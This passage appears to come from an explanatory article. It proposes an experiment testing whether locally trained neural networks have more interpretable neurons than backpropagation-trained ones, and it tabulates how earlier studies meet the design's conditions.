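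The copies would need similar accuracy, since a network that has learned less may have simpler features. Researchers could train every copy to the same target, as Cohen and Gilmore did in one experiment. The copies should also be equally sparse in activity as well as in connections, because a neuron that responds to few images has fewer chances to respond to unrelated ones.

An untrained copy would show how readable the neurons were before learning. Its weights must come from the same distribution as the trained networks' initial weights, which is easy to get wrong. In Leutenegger's comparison with brain scans, two of the four learning rules started from random weights about 2.4 times as large as those of the untrained network. Software errors can also affect the results. The claim that Leutenegger withdrew came from an error that left some layers in training mode while the network processed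 the test images.

Every neuron should receive a score, including those that respond to nothing. In the ordinary ten-layer networks that Cohen and Gilmore trained for comparison, only 7–10% of the hidden neurons still responded to the input at the end of training, so scoring only the active neurons would leave out most of the network. The judges should see images from each neuron's whole range of responses, without knowing which network the neuron came from. Applying a sparse autoencoder to the third copy would show whether local learning offers anything that existing tools do not.

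As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run this test. Of the closest experiments, all but that of Tang and colleagues meet some of its conditions:

| Experiment | Same architecture | Similar accuracy | Similar sparsity | All neurons scored for readability | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krotov and Hopfield, digits | Same size | Yes | No | No, 20 judged by eye | No |
| Miličević and Grbić | Yes | No | No | All filters in one block, for textures | No |
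| Inoue and colleagues | Yes | In some cases | Connections only | No, measured compression | No |
| Leutenegger | Yes | No | No | No, measured similarity to brain scans | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | No comparison network | – | – | No, 430 selected neurons | No |

Tosato and colleagues trained a network with backpropagation on the forward-forward objective, which supplies one of the most useful parts of the design. A practical next step would be to score every neuron in their networks for monosemanticity, comparing networks of equal accuracy.
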